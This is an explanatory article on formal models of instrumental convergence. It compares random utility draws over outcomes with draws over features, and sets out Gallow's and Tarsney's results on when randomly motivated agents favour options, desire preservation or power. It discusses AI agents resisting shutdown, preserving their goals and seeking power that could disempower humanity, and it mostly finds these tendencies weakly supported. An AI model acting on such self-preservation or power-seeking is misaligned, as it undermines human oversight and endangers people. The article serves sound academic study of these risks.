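# Random desires over outcomes or over features: what the independence assumption changes

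## What does it mean to draw an agent's desires at random?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. If true, it could help people who study risks from artificial intelligence predict the behavior of systems whose goals nobody knows. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to test the thesis formally by picking an agent's desires at random, giving the agent a choice, and working out which option it would probably take. The answer depends partly on how they pick the desires. One method assigns a value to each possible outcome independently of the others. Another assigns values to features that many outcomes share, so that similar outcomes end up with similar values.

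### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome, or world, is a complete way things might turn out. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how strongly the agent desires it. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and each new paperclip is worth as much to it as the last. Its utility function could assign 100 to every outcome with 100 paperclips and 200 to every outcome with 200, whatever else differs between them.

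Acts seldom lead to a single outcome for certain. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the one an act brings about. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(x) · u(x)

The sum runs over all outcomes x, u(x) is the utility of x, and P_A(x) is the probability the agent gives to x supposing it performs A. For the paperclip agent, a 40% chance of 200 paperclips and otherwise none has an expected utility of 80, so the agent would prefer a certain 100. Expected utility also applies to decisions in several steps. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), a strategy specifies what the agent does at each point of choice, and every strategy yields a lottery over final outcomes.

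An expected utility maximiser always takes an option with the highest expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, an edited transcript of a conference talk on "the basic AI drives", gives a reason to expect advanced AI systems to behave this way: doing otherwise can waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. A system able to inspect and improve itself would have reason to remove such faults. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind and simply adopts expected utility maximisation as an account of instrumental rationality, meaning skill in choosing means.

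The assumption leaves the agent's final goals entirely open, since any ranking of outcomes is compatible with it. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can set the average utility to zero.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so acts that allow this have very low utility for it, and it will resist being switched off. Space, time, matter and free energy are also useful to it, and Omohundro holds that this is true "for almost all goals".

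The standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which pairs it with the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island. If so, we could infer nothing about what a system wants from its intelligence alone. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to make some prediction possible anyway. According to Bostrom, attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These things are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

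This statement combines the claim that power or resources would be valuable for the agent to have with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the first can be true when the second is false. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction. Money serves many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank, since most people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Any prediction of behaviour requires the second claim. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

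Examples of particular goals cannot settle how likely an agent is to pursue resources. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible may have a use for more computers. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so such counterexamples are always available. Counting utility functions therefore does not help, and a claim about what agents are *likely* to do requires a probability distribution over them.

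With such a distribution, one can test the thesis by calculation. Gallow considers a menu of n acts and asks whether an agent with a randomly chosen utility function has a better than 1/n chance of choosing some act. This is a weak standard, because an act can meet it and still be unlikely, as when one act among a hundred has a 3% chance. Tarsney considers pairs of options and asks which one an agent with randomly generated goals would be more likely to choose.

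### Whose probabilities these are

Two kinds of probability are involved. The probabilities P_A(x) are the agent's own, and describe what it expects its acts to bring about. The probabilities over utility functions belong to an outside observer who does not know what the agent wants. The agent's desires may still be definite, just as a coin that has landed under someone's hand already shows heads or tails while an onlooker gives each a probability of one half.

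A random draw therefore models ignorance about an agent's desires and does not assume that engineers choose goals at random. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random. Gallow grants the assumption to the defender of the thesis but notes that it can reasonably be doubted, because training a system for some task may make a desire to perform that task more probable than the countless alternatives. Results derived from a random draw hold only on that assumption, and whether real systems fit it is an empirical question. The experimental literature has moved in the same direction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of successive training stages of a language model, treats the thesis itself as conditional.

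### Two ways to draw a utility function

The outcome-based draw gives each outcome a value drawn independently from a probability distribution. Gallow's model is of this type. Resemblance between outcomes has no effect on their values. If two outcomes differ only in that one contains a million paperclips and the other a million and one, their values are as likely to be far apart as those of any other pair drawn from the same distribution.

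The feature-based draw starts from a list of properties that outcomes can share, such as how many paperclips exist or how much forest is left standing. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that describes outcome x, and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The utility of x is then

u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If an outcome has features (3, 2) and the weights are (0.5, −1), its utility is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A negative weight means that the agent wants less of that feature. Only the weights are random. Once drawn, they determine the utility of every outcome, so two outcomes with the same features must have the same utility. The outcomes with a million paperclips and a million and one now differ in utility only by the weight on a single paperclip.

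Covariance measures how far two random quantities move together. It is the average of the product of their deviations from their respective means:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

Here E is the average over the random draw. The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the usual measure of spread.

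For the feature-based draw, covariance has a simple form. Suppose that the weights are independent of one another, each with mean zero and variance one. Every outcome then has a mean utility of zero, so the covariance of u(x) and u(y) is just the average of their product. With two features, the product is

[w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x)] · [w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y)]

Multiplying out gives one term with w₁², one with w₂² and two with w₁w₂. The squares average one, because the weights have unit variance. The product w₁w₂ averages zero, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. What remains is

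Cov(u(x), u(y)) = φ₁(x)φ₁(y) + φ₂(x)φ₂(y) = φ(x)·φ(y)

The same steps work for any number of features. The overlap between two outcomes' feature lists thus fixes how closely their values move together.

Statisticians know this construction well. Neal (2011) points out in *CSC 2541*, a set of lecture notes on machine learning, that normally distributed (bell-curve) weights give the values a joint normal distribution. If the means are zero, the covariances determine that distribution completely, so one can start from the covariances without specifying the features. Rasmussen (2016), in *Linear in the parameters models and GP*, gives the simple case of a straight line f(x) = ax + b whose slope a and intercept b are independent normal draws with mean zero and variances α and β. The values of the line at two points x and x′ have covariance αxx′ + β. If we read the line as a utility function with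 one feature, the intercept adds the same amount to every outcome. This raises every covariance by β but doesn't affect any choice, because choices depend on the differences between values.

The outcome-based draw is a special case of the feature-based one. Suppose each outcome has a private feature, equal to 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. Each outcome's utility is then the weight on its private feature, and φ(x)·φ(y) is zero for any two distinct outcomes. The two models therefore differ in how much outcomes have in common to the agent.

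### Independence, exchangeability and sign symmetry

Arguments from random desires rely on three properties of the draw, and a given draw may have some of them without the others.

Values are independent if learning the values of some outcomes doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. For example, if a separate die roll sets the value of each outcome, knowing that the first is a six doesn't help you predict the second.

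Exchangeability means that swapping which outcome gets which value leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we shuffle three cards marked 1, 2 and 3 and deal one to each of three outcomes, all six possible deals are equally likely, so the values are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the first outcome gets the 3, neither of the others can. Independent values are exchangeable only if they come from the same distribution. If one outcome's value comes from a narrow bell curve and another's from a wide one, extreme values are more likely for the second, so swapping them changes the probabilities. Gallow assumes independence and allows such differences in spread, at least for some of the results. Tarsney assumes exchangeability, under the name of symmetry, and explicitly declines to assume independence.

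Sign symmetry holds if a utility function and its mirror image, with every value reversed around the mean, are equally likely. If the mean is zero, the values (3, −1) for two outcomes must be as likely as (−3, 1). An exchangeable draw can lack sign symmetry. For example, a draw might pick one of three outcomes at random, give it a value of 1 and give the other two 0. The mirror image would have one bad outcome and two good ones, which this draw never produces.

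### An example with five outcomes

Suppose outcomes differ in two respects, the number of paperclips and the amount of forest. Each can be high (+1), low (−1) or at its present level (0). Four outcomes form the corners of a square, and a fifth, where neither changes, lies in the middle. The last column below gives the utilities for one draw of the weights, w = (0.8, −0.3), which describes an agent that likes paperclips and mildly dislikes forest.

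| Outcome | Features φ(x) | Utility under the feature-based draw | With w = (0.8, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | (+1, +1) | w₁ + w₂ | 0.5 |
| Paperclips high, forest low | (+1, −1) | w₁ − w₂ | 1.1 |
| Paperclips low, forest high | (−1, +1) | −w₁ + w₂ | −1.1 |
| Both low | (−1, −1) | −w₁ − w₂ | −0.5 |
| Both unchanged | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The outcome-based draw does not depend on the features. Each of the five values is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. Ties have probability zero and no outcome has an advantage, so each is best with probability 1/5.

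We can instead draw the two weights as independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. The best outcome is then the corner whose signs match those of the weights, with utility |w₁| + |w₂|. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so each corner is best with probability 1/4. The corner opposite the best one is worst, with utility −(|w₁| + |w₂|). The middle outcome has utility zero, so it is neither best nor worst unless both weights are exactly zero, which has probability zero.

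Independence fails because the values of opposite corners, such as (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), are always negatives of each other, with a covariance of −2. Neighbouring corners, such as (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), have a covariance of zero because their agreement on paperclips cancels their disagreement on forest. Exchangeability also fails, because swapping the middle outcome's value with a corner's would give the middle a 1/4 chance of being best. Sign symmetry still holds, because weights such as (0.8, −0.3) and (−0.8, 0.3) are equally likely, and switching between them reverses the sign of every value in the table.

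## What follows if the value of every outcome is drawn independently?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the fullest study of desires drawn independently for each outcome, Gallow finds that an agent with such desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and acts that preserve its present desires. Only the last of these is on Bostrom's list of convergent means.

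### The conditions on the draw

The model has a finite number of outcomes, and a utility function can assign them any real numbers at all. Gallow places four conditions on the probabilities:

- Each outcome's value has a continuous distribution, so no exact value has a positive probability.
- All the values have the same mean, μ.
- Each distribution is symmetric about μ. A value at least 3 above the mean is as likely as a value at least 3 below it.
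- The values are mutually independent.

He imposes these conditions because he takes the orthogonality thesis to forbid favouring some desires over others. If we gave a higher mean to outcomes that contain a lot of gold, for example, we would be presuming that the agent likes gold.

This reasoning supports a common mean and symmetry fairly directly. Independence is a stronger assumption because it rules out any tendency to value similar outcomes alike. When Gallow invited comments on an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, some readers objected that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. He defended the distribution as the most natural one he could come up with and asked critics to propose a better one.

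Gallow does not treat the decision as random in this model, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face. He either proves that a result holds in every decision or specifies a particular one.

### Small-world and grand-world decisions

Some of the results depend on how much the description of an outcome includes. Gallow adapts terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, calling a decision "small-world" if at least one outcome could result from more than one of the available acts. In a "grand-world" decision, no two acts can lead to the same outcome, usually because each outcome's description includes what the agent did or some early consequence of it.

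Suppose that for every outcome there is an act certain to bring it about, and that another act might bring about any of them. In a small-world decision like this, the expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of the outcomes' values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. No desires could therefore make the uncertain act better than all the others. In a grand-world version of the decision, reaching an outcome by the uncertain act is a different outcome from reaching it by the certain one. An agent that enjoys not knowing what the future holds could then prefer the uncertain act to every alternative.

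By Proposition 2 of the paper, every act in any grand-world decision is the unique best choice under infinitely many utility functions. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome the act could lead to and 0 to all the rest, so the act has an expected utility of 1 and every other act has 0. Any other pair of numbers also works if the first is larger.

Gallow argues that grand-world decisions are the right ones for assessing the risk from real agents. For example, an agent that wants above all to calculate the digits of pi could either carry on calculating or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. The agent might dislike the interruption, and the model should allow for that.

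The assumption also simplifies the mathematics. In a grand-world decision, the expected utilities of two acts are averages over separate sets of outcomes. If the outcomes' values are independent, the expected utilities of the acts are independent too.

### Comparing two acts

According to Proposition 3, random desires are exactly as likely to make act A better than act B as to make B better than A. This holds for any two acts in any one-off decision, whether small-world or grand-world.

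To see why, shift the scale so that the mean value is zero, and write the difference between the expected utilities as

Z = EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(x) − P_B(x)] · u(x)

For each outcome x, the term in square brackets is a fixed number and u(x) is symmetric about zero, so their product is also symmetric about zero. A sum of independent quantities that are each symmetric about zero is itself symmetric about zero, so Z is as likely to be positive as negative. Gallow proves the claim about sums with characteristic functions, which encode probability distributions. A distribution is symmetric about zero exactly when its characteristic function takes only real values. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their separate characteristic functions, so it is real if each of those is real.

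The result implies that if an agent must either seize a power station or leave it alone, and the two acts have different expected consequences, each act is better with probability one half, however much electricity the station supplies. But an agent that makes only one decision has no later chance to use the electricity. The argument for instrumental convergence is about means that are useful later, so the result is only indirectly relevant to it until the model includes a sequence of decisions.

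Proposition 3 also implies that no act on a longer menu is more likely than not to be the unique best. To be the unique best, an act must beat every rival, and it beats any given rival with a probability of at most one half.

### Longer menus

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility, even though the two acts in any pair are equally likely to have the higher one. This can happen because some acts' expected utilities vary more widely than others, though all have the same mean.

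Suppose the outcomes' values all have variance σ². Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant, and the variances of independent quantities add up. So the variance of the expected utility of A is

Var(EU(A)) = Σ P_A(x)² · σ² = σ² · ‖P_A‖², where ‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(x)²)

The standard deviation of A's expected value is σ‖P_A‖, where ‖P_A‖ is the magnitude of the lottery. The magnitude is 1 if A leads to one outcome for certain, about 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes, and 0.5 for four. A lottery spread over many outcomes averages many independent values, so the high and low ones tend to cancel out. Gallow describes acts with a lower magnitude as leaving more to chance.

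Proposition 4 requires the stronger assumptions that the values all come from the same normal distribution and that the decision is grand-world. The probability that an act is best then increases with its magnitude, if nothing else changes. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

One menu that produces these figures consists of an act with a certain outcome, an act with two equally likely outcomes and an act with four. For three independent normal quantities with the same mean and standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that the first is largest is

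1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ = s₁² / √((s₁² + s₂²)(s₁² + s₃²))

Here ρ is the correlation between two differences, the first quantity minus the second and the first quantity minus the third. For the certain act, ρ is 1/√(1.5 × 1.25), or about 0.73, which gives a probability of 0.38.

| Act | Magnitude ‖P_A‖ | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 38% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
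| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.5 | 29% |

Since the distributions are symmetric, each act is as likely to be the worst as the best. The certain act is more likely to be the best because its expected utility is more often very high or very low.

For a general menu, let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below z. The probability that act 1 is the best of n acts is

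∫ φ(x) · Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖P₂‖) · … · Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖Pₙ‖) dx

The variable x is the act's expected utility measured in its own standard deviations. Raising ‖P₁‖ makes every Φ factor larger, as Gallow argues, only when x is positive. When x is negative, the factors shrink. The proposition still holds for three or more acts because the gains outweigh the losses. To see this, suppose there are n acts and the rivals are alike. At a positive x, each rival has a lower expected utility than the act with some probability p greater than one half. At −x, which is equally likely, that probability is 1 − p. The two cases together contribute pⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Raising ‖P₁‖ raises p, and this sum grows with p if n is at least three. With two acts the sum is always 1, so each act remains equally likely to have the higher expected utility.

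By Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with n acts is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be best, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals, and it beats each of them with probability one half. Beating one rival is evidence that its expected utility is high, so its chances against the next cannot be worse than even. Multiplying n − 1 factors of at least one half gives the bound. The proposition does not require normal distributions or the same spread for every outcome.

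On a menu of three, then, every act has a probability between 25% and 50%. The range widens quickly as the menu grows. With ten acts, the minimum is 1/512, or about 0.2%, compared with an equal share of 10%. An act comes close to the minimum when its expected utility hardly varies and the other acts' expected utilities vary a lot, because it then has the highest expected utility only if all the others turn out below average.

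### Decisions in several steps

In a decision with several steps, the agent chooses a strategy, which Gallow calls a contingency plan. At the start, a resolute agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, and it keeps to that plan even if abandoning it would later have a higher expected utility. An agent that can bind itself in advance behaves the same way. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It predicts what it would choose at the last step, takes this as given when it considers the step before, and continues back to the present.

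The two methods give the same first move for an expected utility maximiser if its desires stay fixed and nobody else predicts its choices. They can give different first moves if the agent's desires might change along the way.

In Gallow's simplest example, Take or Wait, the agent can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. There are n prizes, and the agent takes the last if it gets that far. Each plan leads to one prize for certain, so no plan leaves more to chance than another. A resolute agent takes the first prize only if that prize is the best. If the prizes' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/n, so the agent waits on the first day with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 90% for ten prizes.

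A sophisticated agent reaches the same figure by comparing the first prize with the best later prize. The first prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize, but a much smaller chance of beating all of them. The agent therefore tends to favour moves that keep more choices open.

The same mechanism makes a sophisticated agent inclined to preserve its desires. Suppose it will choose between a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would lead it to choose a. The description of an outcome includes whether the agent changed its desires. Changing them is certain to lead to "changed, with a", while keeping them leads to the better of "kept, with a" and "kept, with b". The agent therefore changes its desires only if "changed, with a" has the highest value of these three outcomes. If the values are independent draws from the same distribution, this has probability 1/3, so the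 agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow states only that the probability of keeping them is above one half.

In a small-world version, the agent cares only about getting a or b. If it prefers b, it keeps its desires, and if it prefers a, it is indifferent. An agent that broke ties by tossing a coin would keep its desires 75% of the time. But this tendency depends on backward reasoning. A resolute agent could plan to change its desires and still take b afterwards. With two possible outcomes on each side, it would be equally likely to change its desires or keep them.

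The later paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take a required means to any goal it has, because by then it no longer has the abandoned one. The objection does not affect the calculation of 2/3, which treats changing desires as an act and evaluates it by the desires the agent has beforehand. But it challenges the assumption that a rational agent must decide this way.

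### Russian roulette

Gallow constructs a case in which favouring more choices leads an agent to risk its life. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing, so Gallow concludes that the agent is much more likely to play.

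A version with at most two rounds shows how large the effect is. The agent can take the safe option immediately, play once and then take it, or play twice. Suppose the values of all outcomes, including those in which the agent dies, are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and the same variance σ². The expected utilities of the three plans then have variances of σ², about 0.72σ² and about 0.53σ². The two plans that involve playing have slightly correlated expected utilities because both include the outcome in which the first shot kills the agent. Allowing for this correlation, the safe option is best with probability about 36%, so the agent plays with probability about 64%.

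The figure is 64%, slightly below the 67% it would be if all three plans were equally likely, because playing leaves more to chance. Allowing more rounds raises the figure, but it levels off below 100% because the agent is less likely to reach each further round. With fixed desires and known odds, sophisticated and resolute agents choose alike, and the figure is the same for both, although Gallow says that a sophisticated agent is more likely to take the safe option.

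When the value of every outcome is drawn independently, the agent's own survival has no special value, and an outcome in which it dies is as likely to be desirable as any other. The agent is more likely to start by playing because playing may lead to further choices, not because it seeks death. Whether a random agent tries to survive therefore depends on how survival is connected with later choices in the decision it faces.

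### Whole plans and first moves

Gallow uses Proposition 3 to compare a resolute agent's complete plans, but the instrumental convergence thesis is usually about particular moves, such as developing better technology. A reader of Gallow's draft raised this objection in the online discussion. One plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another might improve technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But the best of all possible plans could still nearly always begin with better technology, which is what the reader took instrumental convergence to mean.

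The distinction is sound, and Take or Wait illustrates it. Any two prizes are equally likely to be the better one, yet with ten prizes the best plan begins by waiting 90% of the time. The probability that a single plan is best can't exceed one half, but the combined probability of plans that share a first move can. A test of the thesis should therefore compare the probability of each first move with an equal share among the available first moves.

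Gallow had already answered an earlier form of the objection. He stood by the result about pairs of plans, but said he was not at all confident about what a random agent would do in a case like the reader's. If an early move opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes the agent more likely to make that move, but each of those plans is less likely to be chosen because it is less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

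The reader then changed the example to remove both effects. Every action now has a known result, and improving technology does not change the number of available actions. It only increases the size of each later change to some quantity in the world from 0.01 to 0.1. The reader still expected most agents to improve their technology first.

If every complete history of the world has its own value, drawn independently from the same distribution, then improving technology is no more likely to be best than any other first move, because each first move leads to equally many histories. The reader had proposed a Gaussian process, a joint normal distribution whose covariances can give nearby states similar values. Bigger changes could then reach states whose values differ more from one another, which might give better technology an advantage. The objection exposes a gap between what Proposition 3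 proves and what the thesis claims, but the example meant to fill that gap depends on dropping the independence assumption.

### Gallow's conclusions about existential risk

Bostrom suggested in a 2014 book that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he found support this claim weakly at best.

The preference for leaving less to chance has no clear connection with the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition may find it harder to foresee its later choices, which counts against self-improvement. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the preference applies to the whole course of action, including the conflict. An attempt to eliminate humans could depend on how they respond, which might be very hard to predict.

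Removing humans would also have an uncertain effect on how many choices the agent faces later. Humans might threaten the agent's existence, so removing them could allow it more choices. But agents tend to force decisions on one another, so a future without humans might contain fewer. Thorstad cites this argument against inferring that an agent that preserves its options would disempower humanity.

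Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent inclined to keep its desires may resist people who want to shut it down to change those desires, and it might see those people as a lasting threat. But humans may also help the agent get what it wants, depending on what that is. In a complex decision, other considerations could outweigh the agent's inclination to keep its desires.

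An act with a better than 1/n chance of being chosen can still be improbable. For example, a random agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

Gallow therefore finds "some grains of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis but judges it mostly false. He rejects most of it because, for most of the means on the list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This refutes the claim that the agent will favour those means in every situation, but Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of situations. A few counterexamples don't rule that out, particularly as Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. Tarsney similarly describes the argument as primarily negative, because Gallow finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking and does not try to show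 that agents won't seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the argument to show that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we are totally ignorant of an AI system's goals, and regard the wider issue as unsettled. Gallow thinks settling it will take empirical research into what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

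## Which results need independence, and which need only symmetry?

Tarsney derives several results about power without assuming independence. He scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and requires the draw to be exchangeable and to meet two further conditions:

- Full support: every region of possible utility functions with a positive volume has a positive probability, so the draw rules out no kind of goal in advance.
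- Non-uniformity: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent that valued everything equally would in effect have no goals.

Gallow's conditions neither imply these three nor follow from them.

### Choices among sure outcomes

If each option leads to one outcome for certain, only the ranking of the outcomes affects the choice. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank n outcomes. If the desires are drawn exchangeably and ties have probability zero, all of these rankings are equally likely.

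To see why, take two rankings of three outcomes, such as a > b > c and c > a > b. Giving a's value to c, b's value to a and c's value to b turns every utility function with the first ranking into one with the second. An exchangeable draw therefore makes the two rankings equally likely. The same holds for any two rankings of n outcomes. Since the probabilities of the n! rankings add up to one, each ranking has probability 1/n!.

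Each outcome is therefore best with probability 1/n, and a given group of k outcomes contains the best one with probability k/n. Three shuffled cards marked 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as three independent normal draws. So independence isn't needed for the 90% chance of waiting in Take or Wait with ten prizes, or for the 2/3 chance that a sophisticated agent keeps its desires.

### Comparing lotteries

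The expected utility of a lottery depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. Suppose an agent can have outcome a for certain or a 50/50 lottery between b and c. If we assign the values 1, 0.9 and 0 to the three outcomes at random, the certain outcome is better when it gets 1 (against an average of 0.45) or 0.9 (against 0.5), which has probability 2/3. If we assign 1, 0.1 and 0 instead, it is better only when it gets 1, which has probability 1/3. Both random assignments are exchangeable and make all six rankings equally likely.

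In Gallow's Proposition 3, the probability is exactly one half. Sign symmetry guarantees this even if the values depend on one another, because reversing every value also reverses the difference between any two expected utilities. Exchangeability does not guarantee it. The two sets of cards are mirror images around 0.5, so if we toss a coin to decide which set to deal, the draw has sign symmetry and the probability is again one half.

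His lower bound of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ on the probability that each of n acts is best relies on independence. Suppose we randomly assign the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 to outcomes a, b, c and d, with tiny random adjustments to break ties. The values are then exchangeable and have sign symmetry, but they are not independent. The agent can take a, take b, or take a 50/50 lottery between c and d. The lottery is best exactly when a and b both get −1. This has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, because once a gets −1, only one of the three remaining values is −1. With independent values, the lottery would be best with probability at least 1/4.

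### Four kinds of power

Tarsney studies decision trees in which an agent chooses between two subtrees. Each subtree offers a set of lotteries that the agent could bring about by some strategy, including randomised ones. He asks whether a ranking of subtrees predicts the choice. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability one. Each claim must hold for every draw that meets his three conditions, and the agent breaks ties at random.

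Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and defines "wider" in four ways:

| Kind of power | Subtree X gives more power than subtree Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set, so X allows a small shift of probability in any direction from each of them | Absolute |
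| Permuted inclusion | relabelling the outcomes makes Y's set a proper part of X's | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | relabelling the outcomes puts Y's set strictly inside X's | Strict |

The inclusion result does not need exchangeability, because an agent at X can do anything it could have done at Y. X therefore never has the lower expected utility, however we draw the desires. Full support makes the convergence strict, because one of the extra lotteries at X is best under some utility functions. The interiority result needs only that the agent not value every outcome equally, because it can then improve on its best lottery at Y by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

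Exchangeability matters when the two subtrees offer different outcomes. Under exchangeability, a set of lotteries and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better option, and adding lotteries at X cannot make the agent less likely to choose X. This establishes weak convergence for permuted inclusion. Strict convergence can fail because the added lotteries may not make the agent more likely to choose X either. In Tarsney's counterexample, Y gives outcomes a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping a and b turns Y's only lottery into one of X's, so X gives more power. But the agent is as likely to prefer a to b, and so choose Y, as to prefer b to a, and so choose X.

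Permuted interiority rules out such cases. For example, suppose X lets the agent choose between a and b, while Y gives a 50/50 lottery between c and d. There are six equally likely ways to assign two of the four values to a and b. In three, a or b has the highest value, so X is better. In one, a and b have the two lowest values, so Y is better. In the other two, a or b has the second-highest value but neither has the highest, and which option is better depends on how close the second-highest value is to the highest. Exchangeability therefore implies that the probability of choosing X is between 1/2 and 5/6. If the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it is 17/24, or about 71%.

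Tarsney thinks inclusion and interiority cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and it could perhaps have brought about the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources might widen the agent's options in every direction, though he admits that this is quite idealised. An agent may also accept some risk to reach a subtree that gives it more power.

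Tarsney acknowledges that real choices almost always close off some possibilities, so one option rarely includes another. In a grand-world decision, one option can never include another, because no two acts can lead to the same outcome. This explains why survival has an advantage in Tarsney's model but no special value in Gallow's. If staying alive and doing nothing counts as a different outcome from being dead, the agent might prefer to be dead. Tarsney grants that an agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, which would rule out absolute convergence. He expects weaker forms of convergence to hold, since an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it.

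### Agents that are easy or hard to please

The four relations leave many pairs of subtrees unranked. By Tarsney's Proposition 5, no ranking that covers every pair can be convergent for all the draws he allows. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control, which is easiest to follow with three outcomes:

- Removal: the agent eliminates one outcome and gets an even chance of each of the other two.
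- Boost: the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 from removal, which lets it avoid the bad outcome, and 4/5 from boost. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, and gets 1/2 from removal and 3/5 from boost. If each outcome is equally likely to be the exceptional one, a draw that produces only one of these types is exchangeable. Such a draw lacks full support, but exchangeable draws with full support can come as close to it as we like. The probability of choosing removal can therefore be almost one or almost zero, so exchangeability and full support don't determine which subtree is more likely to be chosen.

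Adding independence would not settle the matter. If we rescale the utilities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the middle one r, removal has expected utility (1 + r)/2 and boost has (3 + r)/5. Removal is therefore better if r is above 1/3. If the three original utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, r is also uniform, and the agent chooses removal with probability 2/3.

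Raising each of those independent values to the tenth power pushes most of them close to zero, but they are still independent draws from a single distribution with full support. Before this change, the ratio of the middle value to the highest was below s with probability s², for any s between 0 and 1. Afterwards, it is below 1/3 with probability (1/3)^(1/5), or about 80%. Since r cannot exceed this ratio, the agent chooses boost at least 80% of the time. To predict the choice, an observer needs to know the shape of the distribution as well as whether the values are independent.

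Tarsney finds predictions better supported when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever its goals, an expected utility maximiser could do no better than to have such power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. An agent might still decline to seek power if its prospects were already good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be less predictive in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is usually risky and nobody can get close to absolute power.

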